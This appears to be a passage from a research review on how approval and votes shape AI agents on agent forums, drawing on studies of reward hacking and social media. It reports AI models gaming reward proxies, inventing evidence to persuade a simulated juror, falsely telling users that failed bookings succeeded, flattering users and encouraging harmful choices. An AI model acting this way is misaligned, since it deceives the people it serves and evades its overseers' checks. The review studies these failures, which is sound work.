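The experiment doesn't show that likes caused even the increase in similarity. Agents in the control condition saw no posts by others, while the other group read posts selected and ordered by likes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of likes from the effect of reading posts. A language model tends to reuse words from its context window, so reading any five posts about content labels might have made the agents' wording more alike, whether or not likes added to the effect.

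A third condition, with five posts chosen at random, would separate the effect of exposure from the effect of ranking. The first would be the difference between random posts and no posts, and the second would be the difference between ranked and random posts. Usman and Williamson recommend adding an unranked feed for this reason. If the ranked feed shows every agent the same five posts, the random feed would have to do so too. Otherwise, the ranked feed could produce more similar wording just because all its agents read the same posts.

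How far selection by votes can go depends on the fraction of style that agents take from the feed. For the agents in this experiment, that fraction was above zero but apparently small by the measure used. All the agents ran on small open-weight models with reasoning turned off. In the song experiment, models without reasoning followed the crowd more than those with it, so agents on stronger models might take even less from a feed like this. On the other hand, the agents wrote only short posts on one question for six rounds, which left little room for a style to spread.

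### Rewarding authors at random

None of these studies shows what happens when an agent gets an upvote it would not otherwise have received. Finding out requires giving approval at random. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) did this with people, giving randomly chosen Reddit users an award from an account that either presented itself as a bot or appeared human, with varying explanations. The researchers then examined what the recipients wrote in the next 12 hours.

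The awards did not appear to change how analytic, emotional or moral the recipients' language was. The one significant effect was that recipients wrote in a less positive tone after a bot told them they had won a random lottery. Recipients' later contributions got more votes than those of users without an award only when a human account gave the award for a moral reason. The evidence for this difference is weak, with a p-value of 0.048 among many comparisons, but it suggests that visible approval might affect how other users respond to an author more than it affects how the author writes.

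People don't reliably change their writing after a single reward either, so the lack of a response among Moltbook agents may not be specific to AI. Researchers could test for a response using the same random upvotes that could test for snowballing on Moltbook, by comparing the upvoted agents' next posts with those of other agents. They would also need to run some of the agents themselves, so they could check the logs to see whether an agent had ever looked at its score.

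## What happens when a model is optimised for approval?

Training a model for approval usually improves its answers at first but can later make them worse. Raters approve of most good answers and some bad ones. Early in training, the model gets better at things that both raters and developers want. Later, the easiest way to gain more approval may be to produce more of the bad answers that raters like. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well on a proxy without achieving what the proxy is meant to measure. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

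### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against the small models' scores (the proxy) and scored its answers with the large model, treating that score as true quality.

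They optimized in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. In both cases, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by d, the square root of the KL divergence. True quality, measured from a starting value of zero, followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n sampling

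R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes how fast quality improves early on and β how much the proxy's errors reduce it later. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Under best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain has disappeared at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks at about 37% of the distance at which the gain disappears. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice the peak.

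Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Repeated selection by votes also moves a population away from its starting point, since it is equivalent to RLHF with a weak penalty. In the invented forum with styles A and B, one style's share rises from 20% to 80%. That is a KL divergence of 0.83, about the same as from picking the best of five answers. Whether this is past the peak in quality depends on how voters' preferences differ from quality.

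Random noise in the votes is the less harmful kind of difference. Suppose that a post's score is its quality plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score then comes with

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

extra points of quality on average. If the noise has nine times the variance of quality, a post that scores ten points higher is only one point better. That is inefficient, but quality still never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues did observe a fall, so their proxies must have had errors of some other kind, for instance a liking for some feature of bad answers. By the same reasoning, noise of this simple kind in Moltbook's votes would make selection slow, while a consistent bias among voters could make it harmful.

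Later work found the same rise and fall in quality without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape. Small models in particular picked up on length, but correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

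Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

Moving the model further from the original than the logarithm of the amount of data supports therefore brings no benefit and risks a decline. The formula closely fitted the experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true quality. It also implies that adding comparisons helps very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by only about 41%.

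In both the 2022 and 2026 experiments, the large reward model's scores define what is good. The proxy, a smaller model, goes wrong only because it learned those scores imperfectly. An audience of agents can add a second error, because it may prefer a false post to a true one.

### Competing for a simulated audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They were told to make the text as appealing as possible while staying faithful to the source. A model wrote two versions for each source, and GPT-4o mini played 20 audience members with different personas. Each member read both versions, wrote down some thoughts and chose one. The audience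 never saw the source, so it couldn't tell invented details from real ones.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model to produce the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the losing version. This method is close to a single round of the retraining on picked samples that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, with two candidates. *Text feedback* adds a second task, predicting what each audience member wrote about the two versions, which gives the model information about why a version won.

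Both methods usually made the messages more popular. The largest gain in the main experiment was for Qwen's social media posts, which beat the untrained model's posts in 57.5% of comparisons after training with text feedback. GPT-4o then checked every message for problems. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found one.

| Problem | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
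|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language (elections) | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

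The study's best-known result is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. This was Qwen's rise under text feedback from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Under the same method, Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while its posts also became more popular, so gaining likes did not require more disinformation. Even after training, Qwen's rate was lower than Llama's.

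"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. The check flags any message with numbers or other quantitative claims that are missing from the source. It would flag a post that reports 80 deaths when the article gives 78, or one that adds a correct figure from elsewhere, but not a false claim without a number.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Qwen's social media disinformation again rose under text feedback, from 2.70% to 4.79%, but fell slightly under rejection fine-tuning. Populist language and misrepresentation in sales increased for both models, both methods and both audiences, and the other three problems rose in some cases and fell in others.

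Some of these increases are tiny. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% under rejection fine-tuning, a difference of about five pitches, and the training had barely made its pitches more popular. The study also has no model trained on randomly chosen messages, so it can't separate the effect of the audience's preferences from that of fine-tuning itself. This could matter because Brach and colleagues found that training on forum posts made a model less truthful even without selection by votes. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that even one round of selection by a model audience can shift a model's rhetoric, but weaker evidence that it makes models invent facts.

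In at least one test, people shared the simulated audience's preference for the trained model. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one by the untrained Llama model and one by the version trained with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost exactly its success rate with the simulated audience. The test covered only sales, and the participants, like the simulated audience, could not verify the pitches' claims.

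### Training on a change of belief

More intense training produced a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026). The experiment used records of historical trials at London's Old Bailey. A small Qwen model acted as prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence. A larger Qwen model acted as juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

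With a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor reached about 59% before training and 96% after 100 training steps. Over the same period, it went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to inventing more than six. Wei and colleagues found that the model also invented more in two settings it had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

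To see why, they sorted 8,800 arguments by the strategies they used and compared the results, controlling for the strength of the case. The strategies most strongly associated with success included misrepresenting evidence, inventing it, and pressing the juror with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Logical argument and anchoring (setting a reference point early) also worked. The reward did not depend on whether a strategy was honest, so training strengthened whichever strategies succeeded and were easy to find.

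Some of the inventions were probably not deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor whether its invented claims were in the evidence, later versions wrongly accepted more of them than earlier versions did. But training the model to recognize inventions almost perfectly hardly reduced its use of dishonest strategies. Describing the forbidden strategies in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes identified a strategy as forbidden shortly before using it.

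A direct penalty worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each dishonest strategy, and after 200 steps the number of these strategies had fallen by more than half. With the penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's persuasiveness rose by only 27%, compared with about 75% in the original run. The same large Qwen model served as juror, counted the dishonest strategies and determined the penalty, so part of the improvement may come from the trained model learning to avoid what Qwen notices.

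The contrast with El and Zou's small effects would be expected if harm grows with optimization, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. A change of belief also differs from an upvote, since an agent can upvote a post that leaves its opinions unchanged. The role of prosecutor also encourages one-sided argument.

### Models trained on one another's ratings

Some training methods deliberately use agents' ratings of one another, and their designers try to make approval hard to exploit. In *CoMAS* (2025), one agent proposes a solution to a problem, another criticizes it, and a third scores the solution from 1 to 3. A high score rewards the agent that proposed the solution, and a low score rewards the critic for finding a real flaw. The scoring agent earns nothing for being generous or harsh, and loses reward only if it breaks the required format.

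Nobody on Moltbook gains anything by pointing out that a popular post is wrong. Ratings can also depend on who wrote the answer. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) found that the scores agents give one another shift with visible identity, the order of presentation and the strictness of the judge.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) avoids approval altogether and rewards an answer for being informative about other answers. Suppose several models answer the same question. A further model estimates the probability of model B's answer, reads model A's answer, and estimates it again. Model A's reward is

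ln P(B's answer | A's answer) − ln P(B's answer)

If A's answer raises the probability from 25% to 50%, A scores ln 2, or about 0.69. Flattering the evaluator doesn't raise the score, because the evaluator doesn't rate the answer. Under the method's assumptions, no small departure from honest answering improves A's expected score. However, models with the same training may share mistakes, and a shared mistake also helps predict other models' answers.

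These methods show that ratings by agents can work as a training signal if someone designs the incentives. They provide little evidence about unrewarded votes by agents on posts that no one has to check.

### Chasing approval without training

An agent can also pursue a score while its weights stay fixed, by revising what it writes in response to earlier scores. This is called *in-context reward hacking* when the revisions raise the score but harm something it doesn't measure, such as accuracy or civility. It requires only that the agent have past scores in its context window and some reason to raise its score.

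Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Learning to Make Friends*, gave agents both. Thirty agents running on GPT-4o mini discussed climate change for 15 rounds, took three actions per round, and voted on one another's posts and comments. Before each round, an agent saw its previous reward and planned how to increase it. One part of the reward, for self-presentation, combined the share of the agent's actions that were posts with a measure of how other agents received those posts:

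reward = (1 − b) · (posts / actions) + b · F

F = ½ · [1 + tanh(net likes per post / 29)]

Here b sets the weight of the audience's reaction, net likes are likes minus dislikes, and 29 is the number of other agents.

An agent can raise its score under this formula much more easily by posting a lot than by being liked. With b = 0.5, an agent that writes one post and two comments, and gets five net likes for the post, scores about 0.46. An agent that writes three posts that nobody votes on scores 0.75, because F is one half even without any likes. Schneider and colleagues report that agents could partly control this reward through their own posts.

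Rewards generally rose over the 15 rounds, even for agents without an extra "coach" model that gave them tips, and the coach added only modest gains. This suggests that agents can adjust to a score within a conversation. But the study had no comparison group of agents that couldn't see their rewards, so some of the rise might have happened anyway as the conversation developed. The study is evidence that the conditions for in-context reward hacking are easy to create, but it doesn't show that the harm occurred. It reports rewards and patterns of contact between agents, and doesn't test whether posts became less accurate or more hostile.

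In Moltbook's first weeks, the agents' routine did not tell them to look up their scores, so a crucial part of this setup was missing. An owner would supply that part by adding a line such as "get as much karma as you can" to the agent's instructions.

### Approval from users

Chatbots that learn from their users' ratings face a similar problem. OpenAI says it added such ratings to the reward when training an update to GPT-4o, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

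OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it calls an early assessment, the company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that the model's memory of past conversations may have contributed. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

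Before the release, standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no evaluation for sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update. Asking users whether they like a model can't show whether it has been over-optimised for their approval.

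In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking tool had failed, because users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. It also learned to encourage users who wanted approval for drug use or violence.

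In one version, only 2% of users would reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from hints in the conversation and behaved normally with everyone else. General tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model because they contained few of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up to 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model began talking users out of booking at all, which the filter didn't catch.

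The users in this study were also language models, instructed to react as certain people would. The results therefore show what training does once a rater rewards a harmful answer, but not how many real users or agents would reward one.

### Flattery, overstatement and tailoring

These experiments suggest that approval among agents might favour flattery, overstatement and tailoring to the rater. How strongly it favours each one depends on how models differ from people as an audience.

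*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) offers the best comparison of the two. It used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and acknowledge the replies that change their mind. In each pair, one reply had persuaded the original poster and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply. Their verdicts agreed only slightly with those of the real posters (Cohen's kappa was between 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The models agreed considerably more with one another.

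**Flattery** is probably less effective with a model audience. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer comes from the person it flatters, whereas a forum post has many readers and usually flatters none of them in particular. Chen and colleagues also found that emotional appeals influenced models less than people. The words "we" and "our", which writers often use to build rapport, made a reply less persuasive to models and had no clear effect on people. This evidence is indirect because it concerns persuasion rather than upvoting. A model can still reward flattery if its instructions call for it, as Williams and colleagues' simulated users did. The flattering tone of Moltbook agents may come from developers training the underlying models on human approval, before any agent voted.

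A model audience seems to encourage overstatement through specific details more than through a confident tone. In Chen and colleagues' data, confident wording made replies more persuasive to people but had no detectable effect on models. Models gave more weight than people to signs of credibility, such as expertise, personal experience or reference to authorities. Links and greater length helped with both audiences. If models can't check the details a writer gives, invented ones may work as well as real ones. The extra evidence in the Old Bailey trials fits this pattern, as does El and Zou's sales task, where a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description named no material. But Llama's rate of disinformation fell, so the pattern may not be inevitable.

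Models can also be easy to talk out of a correct answer. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), three rounds of misleading arguments lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a knowledge test from 56% to 27%. Newer models may do better, since *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and those that reason before answering were harder to persuade.

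**Tailoring** to individual readers should be less common on a forum than in a chat. The model that picked out 2% of users could read what each user wrote, while an agent posting on Moltbook does not know which agents will read its post. Replies to a particular agent are an exception, but almost none get upvotes, so votes offer little reward for tailoring them.

Tailoring posts to the audience as a whole may be easier when the voters are AI agents. Human readers disagree about what they like, so a post that suits some will put off others. If most voting agents run on a few similar models and share the same preferences, one way of writing can appeal to nearly all of them. An agent that runs on the same model as its readers may already write that way, because models prefer text like their own.

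## What does research on human social media and recommender systems predict?

Research on human social media suggests that if a forum of agents ranks posts by reactions, angry and divisive posts should rise, and agents should learn to write more of them. Both predictions come from platforms with human readers and depend on features that a forum like Moltbook may lack.

### How an engagement-ranked feed works

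A *recommender system* is software that chooses which items to show a user. On a large social platform, it typically takes a pool of candidate posts and predicts how likely this particular user is to react to each one in various ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

score = Σ weight(reaction) · P(this user reacts in this way)

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and spending at least two minutes on a tweet.

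The weights can matter as much as the predictions. In this invented example, a like always has a weight of 1, and the weight of a reply varies.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening tip | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Political insult | 4% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.54 |

If a recommender gives replies more weight than likes, an insult can rank well above a gardening tip that got more than twice as many likes, even if every reply to the insult is a complaint. People who post see which posts did well and may write more like them, which changes the posts the recommender can choose from next.

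Moltbook's ranking by score is simpler because it uses votes that agents have already cast instead of predicting what a particular agent will do. If its hot feed works like the Reddit formula, replies don't affect the ranking. In that case, an insult that provoked fifty angry replies would need upvotes to rise on Moltbook, while on Twitter the replies themselves could raise it.

### What people react to and what they say they want

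Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023 to find out what Twitter's ranking favoured. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets of each user's ranked timeline while hiding them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

The comparison with followed accounts matters because someone who chooses to follow angry accounts may see an angry timeline regardless of the ranking. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological timelines in standard deviations, which measure how much tweets in the chronological timeline typically vary.

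| Measure | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

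The last two rows show a gap between what people react to and what they say they value. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline makes people spend more time on the site. Yet users only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they preferred the political tweets in the chronological timeline. Reactions are therefore a poor proxy for what readers want, at least in politics.

Ranking posts by what readers say they want has its own problems. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

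The study is a snapshot, and Milli and colleagues point out that the algorithm also partly shapes the chronological timeline. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and users may already have learned to write what it favours. Both would make the true effect larger than the measured one. But they also cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps. Ranking can thus change what people see without lastingly changing their opinions.

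Nobody has run a comparable survey of agents. If an agent were asked whether it would like to see more posts like the one it just upvoted, the answer would come from the same model with the same text in its context window. A vote cast without reasoning and a vote cast after reasoning might be a better parallel to a person's quick reaction and considered opinion. In the song experiment, models that reasoned before answering followed the crowd less, so the two kinds of vote could well differ.

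### How likes change what people post

The best evidence on content for the second prediction, that authors learn from reactions, comes from *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021). The researchers collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people and trained a classifier to detect moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. Half of the users had tweeted about a bitterly contested Supreme Court nomination in 2018, and the other half, who were less political, about an airline dragging a passenger off an overbooked plane.

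The researchers then tested whether likes and shares for outraged tweets on one day predicted more outrage the next. They controlled for how much the person tweeted, how many followers they had, their recent outrage, and reactions to their tweets without outrage. Someone who usually gets five likes or shares per tweet, and gets ten for an outraged one, would express 2 to 3% more outrage the next day, or about one extra outraged tweet for every 40.

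The effect was small, though it was stronger among people with a shorter history of tweeting, who may have had more to learn. The same analysis applied to negative tweets in general found a weaker effect in the political group and none in the other. Because the Twitter data can't prove causation, Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter, where approval for outrage led people to express more of it.

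People also appear to learn how much outrage to express from what is normal in their network, even without likes. Those whose networks contained more extreme users expressed more outrage than expected from their own politics, and likes had less influence on them.

This second route seems more likely for agents, since they only have to read the feed before writing, not look up and remember their scores. Hashemi and Macy found that agents' posts on Chirper.ai grew more similar to those of connected agents the longer the connection lasted. This fits norm learning, although the study can't rule out other causes.

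Likes can also affect how often people post. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, borrowed a theory of how fast a rat presses a lever for food. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means missing likes. In the simplest version of this trade-off, a gap of length τ between posts costs

C/τ + R·τ

where C is the effort cost and R the average rate of reward. The cost is lowest at τ = √(C/R), so doubling the rate of likes would shorten the best gap by about 29%.

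Lindström and colleagues fitted a learning model built on this idea to over a million posts by more than 4,000 people on Instagram and three hobby forums. The model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which likes have no effect. When a person's average rate of likes was high, the gap before their next Instagram post was shorter by about 18%, or some eight hours. In an experiment, 176 people could post memes for 25 minutes and received random numbers of likes. They waited about 11% longer between posts when each post earned 0 to 9 likes than when each earned 10 to 19.

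Some of what looks like chasing likes is habit. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) studied 2,696 Twitter users. Their model fit the data better when it included a tendency to keep posting at one's usual pace. The most frequent posters relied on this habit more than others did.

OpenClaw's heartbeat setting determines an agent's usual pace by scheduling its visits to Moltbook, and posting doesn't tire the agent. The agent can still decide at each visit whether to post, but its owner, who pays for the model's use, has a more obvious cost to weigh against approval. The theory may therefore describe owners better than agents, for instance if an owner disables an agent that nobody upvotes.

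### Raising the score by changing the audience

A recommender can increase engagement by better predicting what its users like, or by changing them so that they react more or become easier to predict.

Suppose a user sees 100 posts a week and reacts to 10% of gardening posts and 5% of angry political ones. Each week of political posts makes the user more political and raises their reaction rate to those posts by five percentage points, up to 30%. A recommender that maximizes each week's reactions always shows gardening and gets 100 reactions over ten weeks. One that maximizes the ten-week total shows politics from the start and gets 225, with 5 in the first week and 30 a week from the sixth. It needs no concept of manipulation to do this, because the extra reactions it gets by changing the user count toward the total.

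Training a recommender only on immediate reactions can fail to prevent it from changing its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed in simulations that if developers train several short-sighted systems and keep copying the ones that score best, they may select systems that happen to change users in ways that raise their scores. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) found that recommenders trained for long-term engagement shifted simulated users' preferences, and proposed predicting such shifts in advance and penalizing them. It is much harder to establish how often this happens on real platforms, because nobody knows what a user's tastes would have been otherwise.

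Moltbook's ranking is a fixed rule, so it can't learn to change anyone. The agents that post there are closer to the recommender in this argument. If owners keep copying the agents that collect the most karma, they could end up selecting agents whose posts make other agents more generous voters, even if no agent plans this. A post could do this by teaching readers a rule such as "upvote anyone who replies to you", which some readers might save to memory. Li's "Karma for Karma" posts were a crude attempt at this.

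Most such effects would last only as long as the text stays in an agent's context window or memory. An audience can also change when agents join or leave. If agents that dislike confessional essays stop visiting, average approval of those essays rises even though no agent's taste has changed.

Training on forum text could have a more lasting effect. One language model can run both the agents that write posts and the agents that vote on them, whereas a recommender's users are people separate from the system being trained. If a developer trains the model on popular posts, their style will become more predictable to it, and models tend to give higher ratings to text that is more predictable to them. The same training run would then change both how the agents write and how they vote. No one has shown this happening with votes between agents, but there is some evidence for the individual steps.

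### Are agents rewarded for anger?

Outrage can spread on an agent forum as it does on Twitter only if agents express it and other agents approve of it or imitate it. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which also reported drift away from personas, used a GPT model to label the emotions in posts and comments from Moltbook's first two weeks and from Reddit. People on Reddit were more often neutral than agents, but they also expressed more anger, especially in comments. Agents expressed more joy, trust and anticipation.

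The study also measured conflict, defined as open antagonism towards another participant. Conflict was about equally common in Moltbook and Reddit posts, but much more common in Reddit comments than in Moltbook comments. Human arguments often escalate in the replies, which seldom happens on Moltbook.

Feng and colleagues conclude that agents disengage from hostility. Only 0.6% of hostile comments received a reply, and of those replies, 64.3% were neutral, 21.4% calming and 14.3% hostile. But agents ignore nearly all comments. Only 0.5% of conversations in the same data reached a reply to a reply, so hostile comments were not obviously less likely to get an answer than friendly ones. The percentages for the replies also exactly match 9, 3 and 2 out of 14. If the sample was that small, it can't show how agents usually respond to an insult.

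Hostility seems to be somewhat contagious. Of 6,814 posts, 301 contained conflict. On average, 14.6% of the comments under these were hostile, compared with 5.2% under the others. When the first comment was hostile, 11.6% of later ones were too, compared with 3.0% otherwise. This is probably partly because language models tend to match the tone of their input, but some topics may also provoke both hostile posts and hostile comments.

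Simulated conversations show a similar pattern. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), the toxicity of a reply correlated moderately (0.39) with that of the post it answered. Agents also became more toxic when grouped with the five most toxic agents.

MoltNet did not test whether angry posts earn more votes. Moltbook's most toxic authors had low upvote averages, which does not support the idea that anger earns votes, though many of their posts may have been spam.

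### Toxic posts on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a better test because researchers have compared reactions to toxic and non-toxic posts there. Hashemi and Macy scored posts with Perspective, a Google tool that rates how rude or disrespectful a text is. About 31% of agents had written at least one toxic post, and these agents received slightly more engagement per post than the rest, by a fifth of a standard deviation. Engagement here combines likes, comments and views, so it isn't a measure of approval.

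Among agents with a toxic post, 80% got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts. The other 20% got far more on their toxic posts, and Hashemi and Macy suggest that these agents could be "super-spreaders" of toxic content.

Chance could produce the same split. Suppose toxicity has no effect, and one post in five gets 101 reactions while the others get 1. An agent with many posts then averages about 21 reactions per post. If many such agents each wrote a single toxic post, about 80% of them would get 1 reaction for it and appear to do slightly worse with toxic posts, while about 20% would get 101 and appear to do much better. Real engagement is similarly lopsided, and many agents may have only a few toxic posts. Identifying true super-spreaders would require checking whether the same agents' toxic posts keep doing well.

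*Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) studied imitation on the same platform, using about 8 million English posts and comments and counting the most toxic 10% as toxic. Agents were more likely to write toxic comments under toxic posts. The number of toxic posts an agent had replied to alone predicted with 87% accuracy whether it had ever written a toxic comment, compared with 61% for always guessing "yes".

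Much of this accuracy may reflect activity, because an agent that writes more comments has more chances both to answer a toxic post and to write something toxic. If every comment had a fixed 2% chance of being toxic, whatever came before it, 95% of agents would have written a toxic one after 150 comments. In the data, the probability of having written a toxic comment rose with the number of replies to harmless posts, but it was higher for the same number of replies to toxic posts, and this difference is the evidence of influence.

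Toxic posts may attract agents that are already inclined to be toxic. Coppolillo and colleagues checked the instructions of agents that wrote toxic comments under both toxic and harmless posts, and found that about 68% had no explicit instruction to produce such content. But instructions can make an agent abrasive without asking for toxicity, and the researchers couldn't see what agents had read without replying.

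The models are also old. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Nous-Capybara, an open-weight model, wrote 83% of the platform's content. Newer models might respond differently to provocation.

These studies provide more evidence that hostility spreads by contagion than that it is rewarded. A hostile post makes hostile replies somewhat more likely, but no study has found that agents generally approve of hostility. Without that approval, votes would not favour hostile posts, but agents could still spread hostility by copying it from their context windows.

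### Simulated feeds

Votes could also favour divisive authors even if nobody designs a feed to do so. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform with 500 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Each agent had a persona, including party and ideology, based on a respondent to a large American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen agent could write about a news story, repost something or follow another agent. It saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts it followed.

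The agents sorted themselves by party, with about 92% of follows staying within a party. This corresponds to an average of −0.84 on the researchers' index of separation, where −1 means that every follow is within a party and +1 that every follow crosses party lines. Ten percent of posts received 90% of all reposts. More partisan agents had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and reposts (0.09). Two other models gave the same general pattern.

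Larooij and Törnberg stress that all this happened without a complex recommendation algorithm, though the basic version did contain a simple one, since the other five posts came from popular content by accounts the agent did not follow. Stronger evidence comes from a version that replaced those five with the newest posts. Attention became much more equal, but the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. So in this simulation, following and reposting were enough to give extreme agents an advantage.

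The advantage was small. A correlation of 0.11 explains only about 1% of the differences in follower counts, and in one of the five runs the correlation was almost zero. Sorting by party was much stronger, but the agents had been told their politics and saw other users' biographies when deciding whom to follow. A model asked to play a Republican may follow other Republicans because that fits the role.

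Simulations of this kind are often meant as evidence about people, but there are good reasons to doubt that evidence. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found that agents wrote few toxic replies when given only a description of the person to imitate, but more when the prompt included examples of that person's comments. The level of toxicity therefore depends partly on how researchers write the prompt. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulation of Voat, a forum similar to Reddit. The simulated opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as the real ones (0.116 versus 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1), while the simulated comments were less toxic than real comments. A single figure for the whole forum would have hidden much of this mismatch.

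Some simulations do agree with human results. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* tested adding verified news to the feeds of 13,835 agents, and the effect had the same direction as in a comparable study with people. But this was one treatment, and a simulation can get the direction of one effect right for reasons that don't carry over to others.

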